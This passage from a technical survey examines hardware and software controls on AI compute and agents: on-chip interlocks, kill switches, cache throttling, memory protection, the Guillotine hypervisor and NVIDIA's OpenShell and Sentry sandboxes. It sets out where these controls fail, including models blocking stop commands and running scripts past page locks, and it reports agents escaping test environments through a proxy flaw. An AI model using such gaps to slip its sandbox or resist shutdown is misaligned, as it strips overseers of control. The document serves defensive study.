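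### A second processor beside the accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would enforce rules that people can change after the chip has left the factory. The accelerator shares a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a smaller chip that checks what the accelerator does. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour placing what they call an interlock on the accelerator's data path. In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through the interlock, so it can stop the accelerator by blocking them. This does not depend on the accelerator's own circuits or on the details of how they work.

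The main engineering choice is where on the data path to put the interlock. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its main memory, 900 gigabytes with neighbouring GPUs and 128 gigabytes over the link towards the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these streams would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own. An interlock at the network end would therefore need the least computing power for encryption. A third party might be able to build it into a replacement network card without the chip manufacturer's help. But an interlock there would not have direct access to the traffic between the chip and its memory, which includes most of the work of running a model. The card might be able to read that memory separately, although current confidential computing blocks such access.

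The enclosure has to stop the owner from cutting out the guarantee processor. A mesh of fine wires embedded in its walls could reveal drilling, because drilling through the walls would change the mesh's electrical resistance. The enclosure could respond by erasing its secret keys or destroying the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest discharging large capacitors into the accelerator, permanently changing thousands of tiny one-time switches, or igniting a thin layer of nanothermite on its surface. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

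Manufacturers already sell sealed enclosures for small cryptographic processors. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the walls. Petrie and Aarne also think that states can probably break today's best enclosures.

The proposals include a wide range of rules.

| Possible rule | What the guarantee processor would check |
|---|---|
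| Training must stay below a computing limit | The number of operations that contributed to each result |
| Training may use only certain data, or a limited amount | Hashes of the data and its total size |
| Some model designs or training methods are off limits | Records of the operations performed |
| Large training runs must include safety tests | Whether the tests ran on schedule, and the scores |
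| A model may run only with its safeguards in place | Which model and safeguards are running |
| Weights may go only to approved machines | The identity of the receiving machine |
| A chip may work only in certain places | How quickly it exchanges messages with a trusted landmark |
| Chips may work only in small groups | How they are connected, and their bandwidth to the outside |
| Some actions need approval | Whether the chip holds a valid licence |

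Even the computing limit takes some care to enforce, because chips that exchange results can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. B's total is 3,000, including A's 2,000. If A added that total to its own 2,000, it would count 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each interlock keep a separate count for every chip that contributed. The interlock sends this list with its data, and the receiver keeps the highest count it has seen for each chip. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes. An interlock that finds the total above the limit can block further work.

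None of these rules concerns the subject a model is working on. One reason, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, is that misuse often depends on what someone does with the result after it leaves the chip. Searching a computer system for vulnerabilities may involve the same computation whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. The chip can enforce a distinction only if the permitted and forbidden computations differ technically.

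The rule about safeguards comes closest to restricting a model's subject matter. It could require an approved model to run with a filter or probe that recognises forbidden topics. Like an attested software image, the guarantee processor would then enforce the presence of a detector that somebody else has to build. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a language model on secure hardware could review a chip's records, but they propose this for finding disguised workloads, such as a training run passed off as inference.

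Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which uses precise power measurements. It is still far from an interlock that can halt a data-centre GPU. They also suggest demanding limits on the added cost to developers, roughly 1–2% in ordinary use or 5% if regulation requires the system.

### A stop message on the memory bus

Forzani's kill switch is simpler and closer to a working circuit. It is one small module that monitors the data a GPU writes to memory, at a point after the cache. If a 64-byte stop message appears there, the module authenticates it and disables or slows the GPU. The module is invisible to the operating system and the model, and no software command controls it.

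The message uses ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard encryption method that also exposes any alteration. The module checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject copies of earlier messages. Forzani implemented the module at register-transfer level, a detailed description of circuit logic from which engineers can produce a chip layout. The two host designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, are open and far simpler than an H100. Tests confirmed that the module authenticated messages correctly, rejected copies and switched as intended.

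The module would take up less than one millionth of a GPU's area. On an H100-sized chip, one millionth of the area holds roughly 80,000 transistors, enough for about two of Petrie's security blocks. A single module takes little space, but it gives an attacker a single target. Storing a secret on the chip is another weakness that Petrie's main design avoids. If many chips shared the same key, an attacker who extracted it from one could forge messages to all of them.

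Delivering the message is a bigger problem, since anyone who controls the GPU's inputs can try to filter it out. Forzani tried to hide the message in ordinary-looking sentences by encoding its bytes in their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent meaning. Recovering it therefore required running a full language model. The disguise was weak, because the sentences stood out in a perplexity analysis, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and the decoding program ran in a recognisably different way from normal inference.

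*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because a device's owner can block any stop command. This is a strong objection to stop commands if the owner is the adversary. It matters less when a company wants to stop its own model, since the company controls the machine and would help deliver the command. The model might still try to block it, especially if it can change the software that sends work to the GPU.

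### Slowing the memory system

A chip can also keep working at a fraction of its normal speed. Ma and Forzani studied how to slow a chip by restricting the memory closest to its arithmetic units. In an NVIDIA GPU, all the processing cores can access the L2 cache, which holds recently used data. Each core also has its own shared memory, divided into banks that can respond at the same time.

Ma and Forzani simulated an A100, an older data-centre GPU, with AccelSim, a program that models a GPU one clock cycle at a time. They ran the main calculations of a language model with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and Mixtral. They chose the four throttles in the table from ten candidates. The table shows the loss when the resource is cut to one eighth or, for latency, when each request takes eight times as long. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

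| Throttle | How it works | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | Stops new data from entering part of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache latency | Holds each request to the L2 cache for extra cycles | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache bandwidth | Limits how often the L2 cache can send a reply | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory ports | Lets fewer memory banks respond at once | 63% | 17% | None |

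A chip slowed by 80% takes five times as long to do the same work. The added circuitry is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors, and the chip can switch between throttling levels in a single cycle.

Shrinking the cache mainly slows the prefill phase of inference, while adding delay to the cache mainly slows decode. In prefill, the chip reuses the same data many times, so a smaller cache forces it to keep fetching that data from main memory. A slower cache has little effect in this phase because the chip has plenty of other work to do while it waits. In decode, the chip has less work to fill the time, so each extra delay slows it down.

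The effect also depends on how many requests the chip handles together. When Ma and Forzani increased the number of tokens per calculation, the latency throttle became less effective and the others became more effective. The crossover came between 512 and 1,024 tokens. A system that relied only on the latency throttle could therefore lose much of its effect if the operator used larger batches.

The effect of combining throttles is less predictable. If two throttles that each halve the speed acted independently, the chip would run at a quarter of its normal speed. Most pairs slowed the chip less than independent throttles would, because both restricted the same bottleneck. A few pairs slowed it more, such as a smaller cache and slower main memory, because a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory.

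The throttles take a short time to reach full effect. After the largest cut, the shared-memory throttle settled within about 5,000 cycles, the bandwidth throttle in 5,000 to 7,000, and the cache-size throttle in about 80,000. The cache-size throttle is slower because data already in the closed part of the cache remains usable until new data replaces it. At the A100's clock speed of 1.41 gigahertz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. Ma and Forzani mistakenly give this as 50 milliseconds.

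They describe the throttles as selective, meaning that they slow other kinds of program less. In tests on six such programs, including scientific and graphics software, the cache throttles slowed them far less than they slowed the language models. The same was true of the shared-memory throttle, except on one physics-style program that relies on that memory. Disabling cores slowed nearly everything. Selectivity helps on a chip that runs a mixture of programs, but the throttles would slow a model's work on tax and toxicology about equally, since its memory traffic hardly depends on the topic.

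The shared-memory throttle came from *The AI Kill Switch*, a Princeton thesis by Malek (2026), who also implemented it at register-transfer level. Ma and Forzani added the mechanisms to their simulator and estimated the circuits they would need. They expect the trends to hold on newer GPUs, which use similar memory systems, but the exact losses may differ.

### How far a model gets before it stops

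How much a model can write before a stop takes effect depends almost entirely on how long the decision to stop it takes. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 milliseconds per token. The table compares the delays, assuming the model writes at full speed until it stops.

| Source of delay | Time | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticating Forzani's stop message | 1 microsecond | 0.00005 |
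| Shared-memory throttle settling | 3.5 microseconds | 0.0002 |
| Cache-size throttle settling | 57 microseconds | 0.003 |
| A detector that takes a second | 1 second | 50 |
| A person who takes five minutes to decide | 5 minutes | 15,000 |
| A licence with a full day's allowance left | 24 hours | 4.3 million |

The circuits act in much less time than it takes to generate one token, so making them faster would not help. A detector that takes a second lets through 50 tokens, enough for a couple of sentences or a harmful command.

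One answer is to hold the text back until the detector has checked it. Fifty tokens take up only a few hundred bytes, so storage is not a problem. If the detector can keep up with the model, the user waits an extra second at the start and then receives text at the normal speed. An agent's commands could be held in the same way. Holding output back keeps forbidden text from leaving the system, but the chip still does up to a second of out-of-scope reasoning. That is acceptable if the purpose is to protect the outside world, but it breaks a rule that forbids the reasoning itself.

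Slowing the chip can also limit how much a model writes while a detector checks it. Suppose a fast but crude detector triggers the slowdown while a better one takes a second to check. If the chip loses 80% of its speed, the model would write about 10 tokens in that second instead of 50.

Expiring licences are much too slow to respond to a change of topic in the middle of an answer. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users. Shorter licences would stop an offender sooner, but would also make every interruption in the licensing service more disruptive. Expiring licences suit decisions about who may operate a chip, which people make over days or weeks.

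### Other users' work

A data-centre GPU usually serves many people at once. In Ma and Forzani's decode simulations, the GPU handled 128 requests together. Stopping the chip because of one suspicious request would interrupt the other 127. If the model is spread over eight chips, stopping one would leave the other seven without the results they need.

Slowing the chip lets everyone keep working, but the deepest setting still removes most of the capacity. Suppose a person needs a minute to review an alarm. The 128 users lose 128 user-minutes in a full stop and about 102 in an 80% slowdown. The main benefit of slowing is that nobody is cut off or loses unsaved work, which matters most if many alarms are false. With a 50% slowdown, users would lose only 64 user-minutes, but it would hinder a real attack less.

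Slowing a chip works best against harm that takes a lot of computation, such as an agent attacking thousands of computers. Ma and Forzani argue that slowing the chip gives people time to investigate, or forces the attacker to switch to a weaker model. Neither effect helps much against a short, dangerous answer. A 500-token recipe that normally takes 10 seconds would take 50 on a chip slowed fivefold, and a weaker model might be able to produce it too.

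Software can be more precise, since a serving program can drop one request and continue with the others. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to suspend a single account or use pattern, as well as stop a model completely. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and a graduated response, such as throttling a model or disabling one of its capabilities. The bill doesn't require a switch in the chip. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on November 26.

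A serving program can do all this only while it works as intended. The hardware stop is cruder because it is meant for cases where the serving program has failed, when losing 127 other requests may be acceptable.

### Who holds the keys

Any remote off-switch gives someone power over other people's computers. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure. The company compares them to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to speak out. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected tracking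 features in its H20 chips.

NVIDIA's argument about secret controls applies less to the academic proposals. The flexHEG designs would be open source, and outsiders could compare sample chips with the published plans. The worry about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Under Petrie's design, a thief who obtained the signing keys could license any number of chips, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups of the keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

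Requiring more signatures makes a licence harder to forge but easier to block. If k of n key holders must sign, a thief needs k keys to forge a licence, but n − k + 1 holders can block one by refusing to sign. With five holders and three signatures, both numbers are three. If the requirement rises to four, a thief needs four keys, but any two holders could shut down every chip that depends on them. A deadman's switch makes the risk of a shutdown more serious, since the chips stop when the holders merely fail to agree.

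The flexHEG proposals offer some protection against this. Petrie and Aarne would require different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests a baseline set of rules that would always permit small-scale or pre-approved work, even after a licence expired. But a loophole in the baseline would be hard to fix later, because owners would have little reason to accept the fix. The same report suggests letting owners voluntarily bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period. This removes much of the outside control, but it only works for owners who want to commit.

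Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, and he expects many states to reject a system that gives someone else that power over them. He notes that nobody has worked out in detail how countries would share the authority. Restricting computation by subject would make the problem worse, because the people who set the rules would also decide which topics others may use a computer to think about.

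The American bill doesn't use shared keys. The government could order a company to act but would have no switch of its own, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. Such an order may work on a company under American law, but it can't stop a stolen chip abroad. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear, even within the United States, who would trigger such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

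### The chips already in use

A new circuit would not limit chips that companies have already bought. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the older generation would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total of 3.7 to 7.9 years is broadly in line with the estimate Ansari cites for on-chip mechanisms in general.

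Even this is probably optimistic for restricting what models work on. Training a frontier model takes thousands of recent chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for example, fits on two 80-gigabyte GPUs, with room left for a short conversation. Owners of such GPUs could keep running downloaded models on any subject for as long as the hardware lasts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says that its approach can govern only the most compute-intensive AI, and that finding smaller-scale misuse would still require ordinary intelligence work.

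Supporters have several replies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on the governance of downloadable models, acknowledges that the transition would be long but points out that the ungoverned share of computing power would shrink as new chips came into use. If developers released their best models only in encrypted form for the new chips, older chips would gradually fall behind, though they could still run every model that was already public.

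A firmware update could reach some existing chips much sooner. Ansari describes a scheme in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which uses licences to unlock processor features. But firmware is easier to attack than a circuit. Petrie and Aarne describe how an attacker can load altered firmware and disturb the voltage as the chip checks the firmware's signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept it.

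For chips that can't take such an update, *How to Catch a GPU* considers controls outside the chip, such as tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors would have the chips switched off if these controls could not provide enough assurance. This is feasible for a large data centre that an inspector knows about, but much less feasible for a few GPUs in an office.

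Firmware updates and new circuits would both need the manufacturer's help. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years starts from the day a manufacturer begins work. NVIDIA says it will never put a kill switch in its chips.

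## Controlling which memory and devices a model can reach

Memory protection, unlike a kill switch, is already built into almost every processor on sale. Operating systems have used it for decades to stop programs from reading or changing one another's data. The same principle can limit which files, databases and devices an AI model can use.

### Pages, permissions and faults

A computer's memory is a long row of bytes, each with a number called its physical address. Programs use virtual addresses instead, and a circuit called the memory management unit translates each one into a physical address as the program runs. The circuit maps memory in blocks called pages, which are often 4,096 bytes long on a CPU. The operating system keeps a page table for each program, which lists where every virtual page is in physical memory.

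Suppose a program reads virtual address 10,000. Counting from zero, that is byte 1,808 of page 2. If the table places virtual page 2 at physical page 7, the processor reads physical address 7 × 4,096 + 1,808 = 30,480. Another program can use the same virtual address and reach different data, because it has its own table.

Each entry in the table also has permission bits, which determine whether the program may read the page, write to it or execute its contents as instructions. If the program tries something the bits forbid, or uses a page with no entry, the processor raises a fault. It abandons the instruction and switches to the operating system, which usually ends the program. The processor keeps recent translations in a small cache, so these checks take very little time.

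The kernel, the core of the operating system, writes the page tables, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can grant any permission. A hypervisor can guard against this with a second set of tables, which the kernel can't change, that limits the physical memory available to each operating system.

A network card or GPU can read main memory without going through the CPU's memory management unit, so devices need a separate check. An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates the addresses that each device uses and blocks any access that the device's tables don't allow.

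Page protections apply to whole pages, so a faulty program can still overwrite one piece of its own data with another. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, attaches limits to individual pointers, the values a program uses to refer to memory locations. A CHERI pointer, called a capability, contains an address, the bounds of the region it may reach, and its permissions. If a function receives a capability for a 100-byte region and tries to read the 101st byte, the processor raises a fault, even if that byte is on the same page. Software can narrow a capability before passing it on but can't widen it. It also can't forge one, because the hardware marks each genuine capability with a hidden bit and clears the bit if ordinary data overwrites the pointer.

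| Protection | What it checks | Smallest region it can protect | Present in machines with data-centre GPUs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page tables | A program's memory accesses | One page | Yes, in both the CPU and the GPU |
| IOMMU | A device's accesses to main memory | One page | Yes, on the CPU's side |
| CHERI | Each use of a pointer | One byte, for small regions | No |

Researchers at Cambridge have added CHERI to a small experimental GPU, but NVIDIA doesn't sell a GPU that has it. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the driver and firmware set up page tables, often with 2-megabyte pages. One serving program normally holds all of a model's weights, so the tables prevent other programs from accessing the model but don't separate one part of the model from another.

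A language model's weights are data, and the serving program determines the order in which the chip reads them, so the model doesn't pick memory addresses the way an ordinary program does. To open a file, a model working as an agent writes a command as text, and other software carries it out, usually on a CPU. Limits on what an agent can reach therefore apply mainly to that software.

### Separate cores for the model

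*Guillotine* treats the deployed model as the attacker. An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores with the software it supervises. The hypervisor's work leaves traces in shared caches, which the supervised software can sometimes detect from small differences in timing. *Guillotine* would run the hypervisor on separate cores with separate memory. The model's cores would have no wires to the hypervisor's memory, so a mistake in a page table couldn't expose it.

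The hypervisor's cores could pause a model core, run it one instruction at a time, read its memory or cut its power. To stop a model from adding code to improve itself, they would also lock the model core's page permissions so that it could neither create new executable pages nor change existing ones. But the lock covers only machine instructions, and the processor handles a script as ordinary data. If the approved software included a Python interpreter, the model could write and run a new program without a new executable page.

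Every use of a device would go through the hypervisor.

1. The model core writes a request into a region of memory that it shares with the hypervisor, and sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core.
2. The hypervisor core examines the request.
3. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor core operates the device itself.
4. It puts the result in the shared region and interrupts the model core.

Devices here include GPUs and the network and storage behind any database the model consults, so the hypervisor would have a complete record of what went in and out. But the extra step could slow the model down. Unless the model's software bundled its GPU commands, the small delays on each one would add up, as they did in confidential mode.

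The design has six levels of isolation. They run from normal operation, through extra logging and a complete block on devices, to cutting the power and finally destroying the machines. Seven administrators control the level. Any three can raise it, but lowering it takes five, so a model that deceived four of them still couldn't loosen its isolation. But any three could also shut down a legitimate service.

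*Guillotine* treats the misbehaviour detector as a black box that receives observations and returns a verdict, and it doesn't define misbehaviour. The hypervisor could let the detector inspect each step of the model's computation, and could alter the intermediate results if the detector found a problem. A detector for out-of-scope reasoning would be well protected if run this way, but someone would still have to build it.

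The hypervisor hasn't been built either. *Guillotine* is a workshop paper with no measurements, and its design calls for new processors. The paper also recommends proving mathematically that the hypervisor's software is correct, which has taken years for similar software.

### OpenShell and Sentry

NVIDIA has gone further towards a product. In September 2026, after several AI companies reported that agents had escaped their test environments, NVIDIA (2026) introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform. It combines OpenShell, open-source software that confines agents running on a CPU, with Sentry, a watchdog on a separate processor.

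OpenShell puts each agent in a sandbox, an environment with its own limits. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the software denies access by default and grants only the permissions that the declared task needs. The table draws on NVIDIA's documentation.

| What OpenShell limits | How it enforces the limit | Can the operator change it while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel | No |
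| Processes and requests to the kernel | Seccomp, another Linux feature, and an account without administrator rights | No |
| Network connections | A proxy that checks requests against a policy | Yes |
| Passwords and keys for other services | The proxy, which inserts the real ones after its checks | Yes |

All of these controls are software. The file and process limits depend on the Linux kernel, which uses page permissions to protect its own memory. These limits still apply when an agent writes a new program or starts another process, so they cover the Python script that *Guillotine*'s page lock would miss. For supported types of traffic, the proxy can apply network rules that let an agent read from a service but not write to it.

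OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which checks whether a policy's permissions stay within a ceiling that the organisation has set (NVIDIA, 2026). If they don't, the prover can identify a specific action that would exceed the ceiling. Such a proof is feasible because the rules concern exact things, such as a file or a type of request. It establishes what the policy permits, but the policy may still permit something its writer would regret.

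NVIDIA tested OpenShell by having agents try to get write access to a protected code repository in ten sessions of 30 minutes and two of two hours, according to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This is encouraging evidence for adding a fixed check behind an AI reviewer, but NVIDIA was testing its own product, and the agents pursued a single goal for nine hours in total.

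Sentry runs on the BlueField-4, a data processing unit (DPU). A DPU is a network processor with its own computing cores and memory, and it can handle a server's traffic separately from the server's CPU. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* describes one NVIDIA system design in which the agent software runs on a CPU and has to send its prompts through the BlueField-4 to reach the model.

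According to NVIDIA's press release, Sentry can use this position to inspect the agent's requests and the responses, verify the agent's identity, and enforce rules on which data, tools and services the agent may use. NVIDIA also argues that monitoring and enforcement on a BlueField continue even if an attacker takes over the host computer, because the BlueField is isolated from the host. This is an advantage over OpenShell alone, where an agent that broke into the kernel could disable the sandbox.

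Sentry runs as programmable software on a separate chip, the DPU, so calling it "in silicon" is an overstatement. Whoever administers the DPU can change the rules and loosen the restriction. Sentry also has to read the traffic, and end-to-end encryption between the agent and an outside service would hide the contents unless the DPU had the keys.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross its boundary, but the press release reports no test of this. Even a millisecond could be too long to prevent a leak. NVIDIA (2026) says that security features for storage systems built on the BlueField-4 can enforce access rules at up to 800 gigabits a second, which is 100 megabytes per millisecond. Blocking a forbidden request is safer than quarantining the agent afterwards, and an access rule can do this if the DPU checks the request before forwarding it.

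The same announcement describes DOCA Vault, which limits the files each AI workload can open. A related service, DOCA Argus, inspects parts of the host's memory from the DPU. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025) lists new processes, suspicious network connections and the hashes of running programs among the things Argus reports. These reports help find an intruder but don't show what a model is working on.

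Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German report on the system, notes that these controls are in the DPU, not the GPU. It adds that specialised AI models could help Sentry look for unusual behaviour, but leaves open whether Sentry can reliably catch everything unwanted. Such a model could also classify passing prompts by subject. It would be better protected than an ordinary text filter but would make the same kinds of errors.

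The recent escapes show where access controls are likely to fail. According to The Indian Express (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a proxy for software packages. OpenShell also controls network access through a proxy, so a flaw there could let a model out in a similar way. A second barrier on separate hardware would then be valuable. At Anthropic and Meta, configuration errors gave models under test access to the real internet. Denying access by default makes such errors less likely, but a person can still write a policy that grants too much access.

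### Checking commands to machinery

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose a similar checkpoint for AI that controls physical systems. The AI runs on one device, and a rule-enforcement module on another checks each command before it reaches the machinery. In a self-driving car, for example, the module would reduce a steering angle that was too large for the car's speed. They built a prototype and give a formal proof that even an infinitely intelligent AI couldn't get an unacceptable command past the module.

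The proof assumes that the AI can't attack the hardware physically and that people can write adequate safety rules. The second assumption is plausible for steering, where a formula can give the maximum angle. A guarantee about subject matter would depend mostly on that assumption, because nobody has a comparable formula for deciding whether a paragraph of chemistry is acceptable.

### Can memory traffic reveal the subject?

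Access controls work best when a forbidden activity needs a file or device that a permitted one doesn't. A dense model reads the same weights from memory whether it is processing text about chemistry or poetry, so page permissions can't block one topic without blocking the other.

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a table of weights, W, by a list of activations, x. Each number in the result is

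yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ.

The chip needs every weight in the table W to compute all the results, whatever the values of the input x. The prompt changes x, but W stays at the same addresses. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the chip reads almost all of the 140 gigabytes of weights for each step of decoding, whether the prompt is about poetry or chemistry. The size of the key-value cache doesn't depend on the subject either.

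This limits any detector that works only from memory addresses, however sophisticated it is. If permitted and forbidden requests produce the same pattern of addresses, then

P(alarm | forbidden) = P(alarm | permitted).

A detector that flags 1% of permitted requests would catch 1% of forbidden ones, and catching 90% of forbidden requests would mean interrupting 90% of permitted ones. In practice, forbidden requests might differ from permitted ones in typical length, which would help the detector a little, but a user could easily remove that clue by writing a longer or shorter prompt.

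Even a dense model reads only part of one table, at the start of the computation, when the chip looks up one row of numbers for each token. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, this table has 128,256 rows of 16 kilobytes each, or about 2.1 gigabytes. Anyone who could see the exact addresses could reconstruct the text. A monitor that recorded only which 2-megabyte page the chip was reading could narrow each token down to about 128 candidates. But the serving program already has the text, so recovering it from memory addresses would only give the monitor the input for an ordinary text filter.

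Other exceptions depend on how the operator has built the system.

Many systems retrieve documents from a database and add them to the prompt. A request for a toxicology paper is easy to tell apart from a request for a tax ruling, so an access rule can refuse the toxicology request. This works well if the model needs the documents, but it does little if the model learned the same facts in training, because those facts are stored in weights that the chip reads whatever the request.

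**Adapters for particular tasks.** An operator might keep a separate adapter, a set of extra weights that can be very small, for each subject and load the one that a task needs. A common type leaves a table of d × d weights unchanged and adds two narrow tables of d × r weights each. With d = 8,192 and r = 16, that is 262,144 extra weights, or about 0.4% of the original 67 million. The operator could place the chemistry adapter on its own memory pages and withhold permission to read them. This would remove whatever the adapter adds, but the underlying model would keep what it already knows about chemistry. The choice of adapter shows which subject the operator selected, but the user may ask about something else.

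**Expert routing.** In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights the chip reads vary with the input, but serving many users at once hides much of this variation. Mixtral routes each token to two of eight experts in each layer. If the routing were even and independent, the chance that a batch of 128 tokens would leave a particular expert unused would be (3/4)¹²⁸, about one in 10¹⁶. The chip would read nearly all the experts at every step, so a monitor would have to follow each token's routing separately.

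### A tax assistant with limited access

A firm might deploy an agent for tax work that can read only one client's records and a library of tax law, and can connect only to the tax authority's filing service. OpenShell or a similar system could enforce these limits, with a DPU as a second barrier. The agent would then have to defeat the controls before it could order chemicals, break into another company's network or upload the client's records to a stranger's server.

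Controlling which memory and devices a model can reach does restrict its scope, and for many purposes this may be more useful than restricting subject matter, because much of the harm an agent could do requires access to something outside the model. The rules are also exact, so they should cause few false alarms if the firm has listed the permissions correctly.

The agent could still do harm within those permissions. For example, an agent whose job is to file returns could file a false one. The Indian Express notes that the platform doesn't by itself prevent such mistakes, deception or bad decisions.

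The controls also wouldn't stop a user from asking the tax assistant how to make a nerve agent. The model would send its answer through the same channel as its tax advice, and the firm can't close that channel without making the assistant unusable.

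## Storing a capability in memory that can be locked

Page permissions could restrict which subjects a model can handle if its developer arranged the weights by subject. If all of a model's chemistry knowledge were stored in a separate block of weights, a chip could enforce a ban on chemistry by preventing reads from that block. Nobody would have to interpret the model's reasoning, because without those weights the model would be poor at chemistry whatever the user asked. The difficulty would be in training, where the developer has to get the knowledge into the block and keep it out of the rest of the model.

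### Masking an expert

Mixture-of-experts models are the obvious place to start, because their weights already come in separate pieces. In each layer, a small table of weights called the router, W, multiplies the token's activations, x, to give every expert a score:

r(x) = Wx.

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x).

The sum covers the selected experts. Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its share, which the layer computes from the scores so that the shares add up to one.

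Software forbids an expert by adding a mask to the scores before the layer selects the top k. The mask is 0 for a permitted expert and −∞ for a forbidden one, so the layer never selects a forbidden expert. Suppose k is 2 and four experts score 2.0, 1.5, 0.3 and −1.0. Without a mask, the layer runs experts 1 and 2, with shares of 0.62 and 0.38. If the mask forbids expert 2, the layer runs experts 1 and 3, with shares of 0.85 and 0.15. The model keeps working without expert 2, so forbidding it by mistake gives the user a worse answer instead of an interruption.

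In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) used such a mask to control access to a newly trained skill. Their main test used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. They froze all its existing weights, added 16 private experts to each of two layers, and trained these experts on about 8,500 examples of tool use, in which a model calls a program with the right arguments. In those two layers, authorised requests can use only the private experts, and all other requests can use only the original ones. The permission comes from the operator's records, so nothing in the prompt can change it, and a request with a missing or malformed permission is treated as unauthorised.

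Huang and Singh make three claims: that the private experts don't run for unauthorised requests, that training changed only the private experts, and that the private experts make the model better at something. The first two can hold even if the private experts don't make the model better at anything.

The evidence for the first claim is good. The tests covered 64 scenarios, including prompts that impersonated an administrator, malformed permissions, and batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised users. In some, an unauthorised request tried to reuse the key-value cache of an authorised one, which could have carried over some of the private experts' work. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the system was supposed to refuse access. Readings from separate monitors attached to the experts matched the routing log exactly. Checks of the frozen weights before and after training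 supported the second claim.

They also trained an adapter with almost exactly the same number of extra weights and put it behind a software switch. With the switch off, parts of the adapter still ran 1,225 times, compared with about 2.9 million times with it on. That is only 0.04%, and a better switch might have brought it to zero, but it is a good reason to check which weights actually ran instead of relying on the switch's setting.

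Whether the private experts helped depended on the test.

| Test of tool use | Original experts | Private experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks similar to the training examples | 56% | 61% | +5.0 points |
| 75 tasks from a separate benchmark | 50.7% | 72.0% | +21.3 points |
| 160 harder tasks, sealed until the final run | 15.0% | 14.4% | −0.6 points |

The five-point gain comes from just five tasks, so it could be luck. The larger gain is more convincing, although the ordinary adapter did nearly as well, at 70.7%.

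A user without permission could still complete about half the tasks in the second test. The mask blocks what the private experts added, but the original experts and the shared parts of the model keep whatever skill they had. Huang and Singh say that a refusal doesn't show the public model lacks the capability. Their guarantee also depends on a lot of trusted software, including the identity service, the routing code and the cache manager. Anyone who can edit the routing code can delete the mask. A lock in the chip might fix that weakness, but it wouldn't block skills that the public weights already have.

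### What ordinary training does

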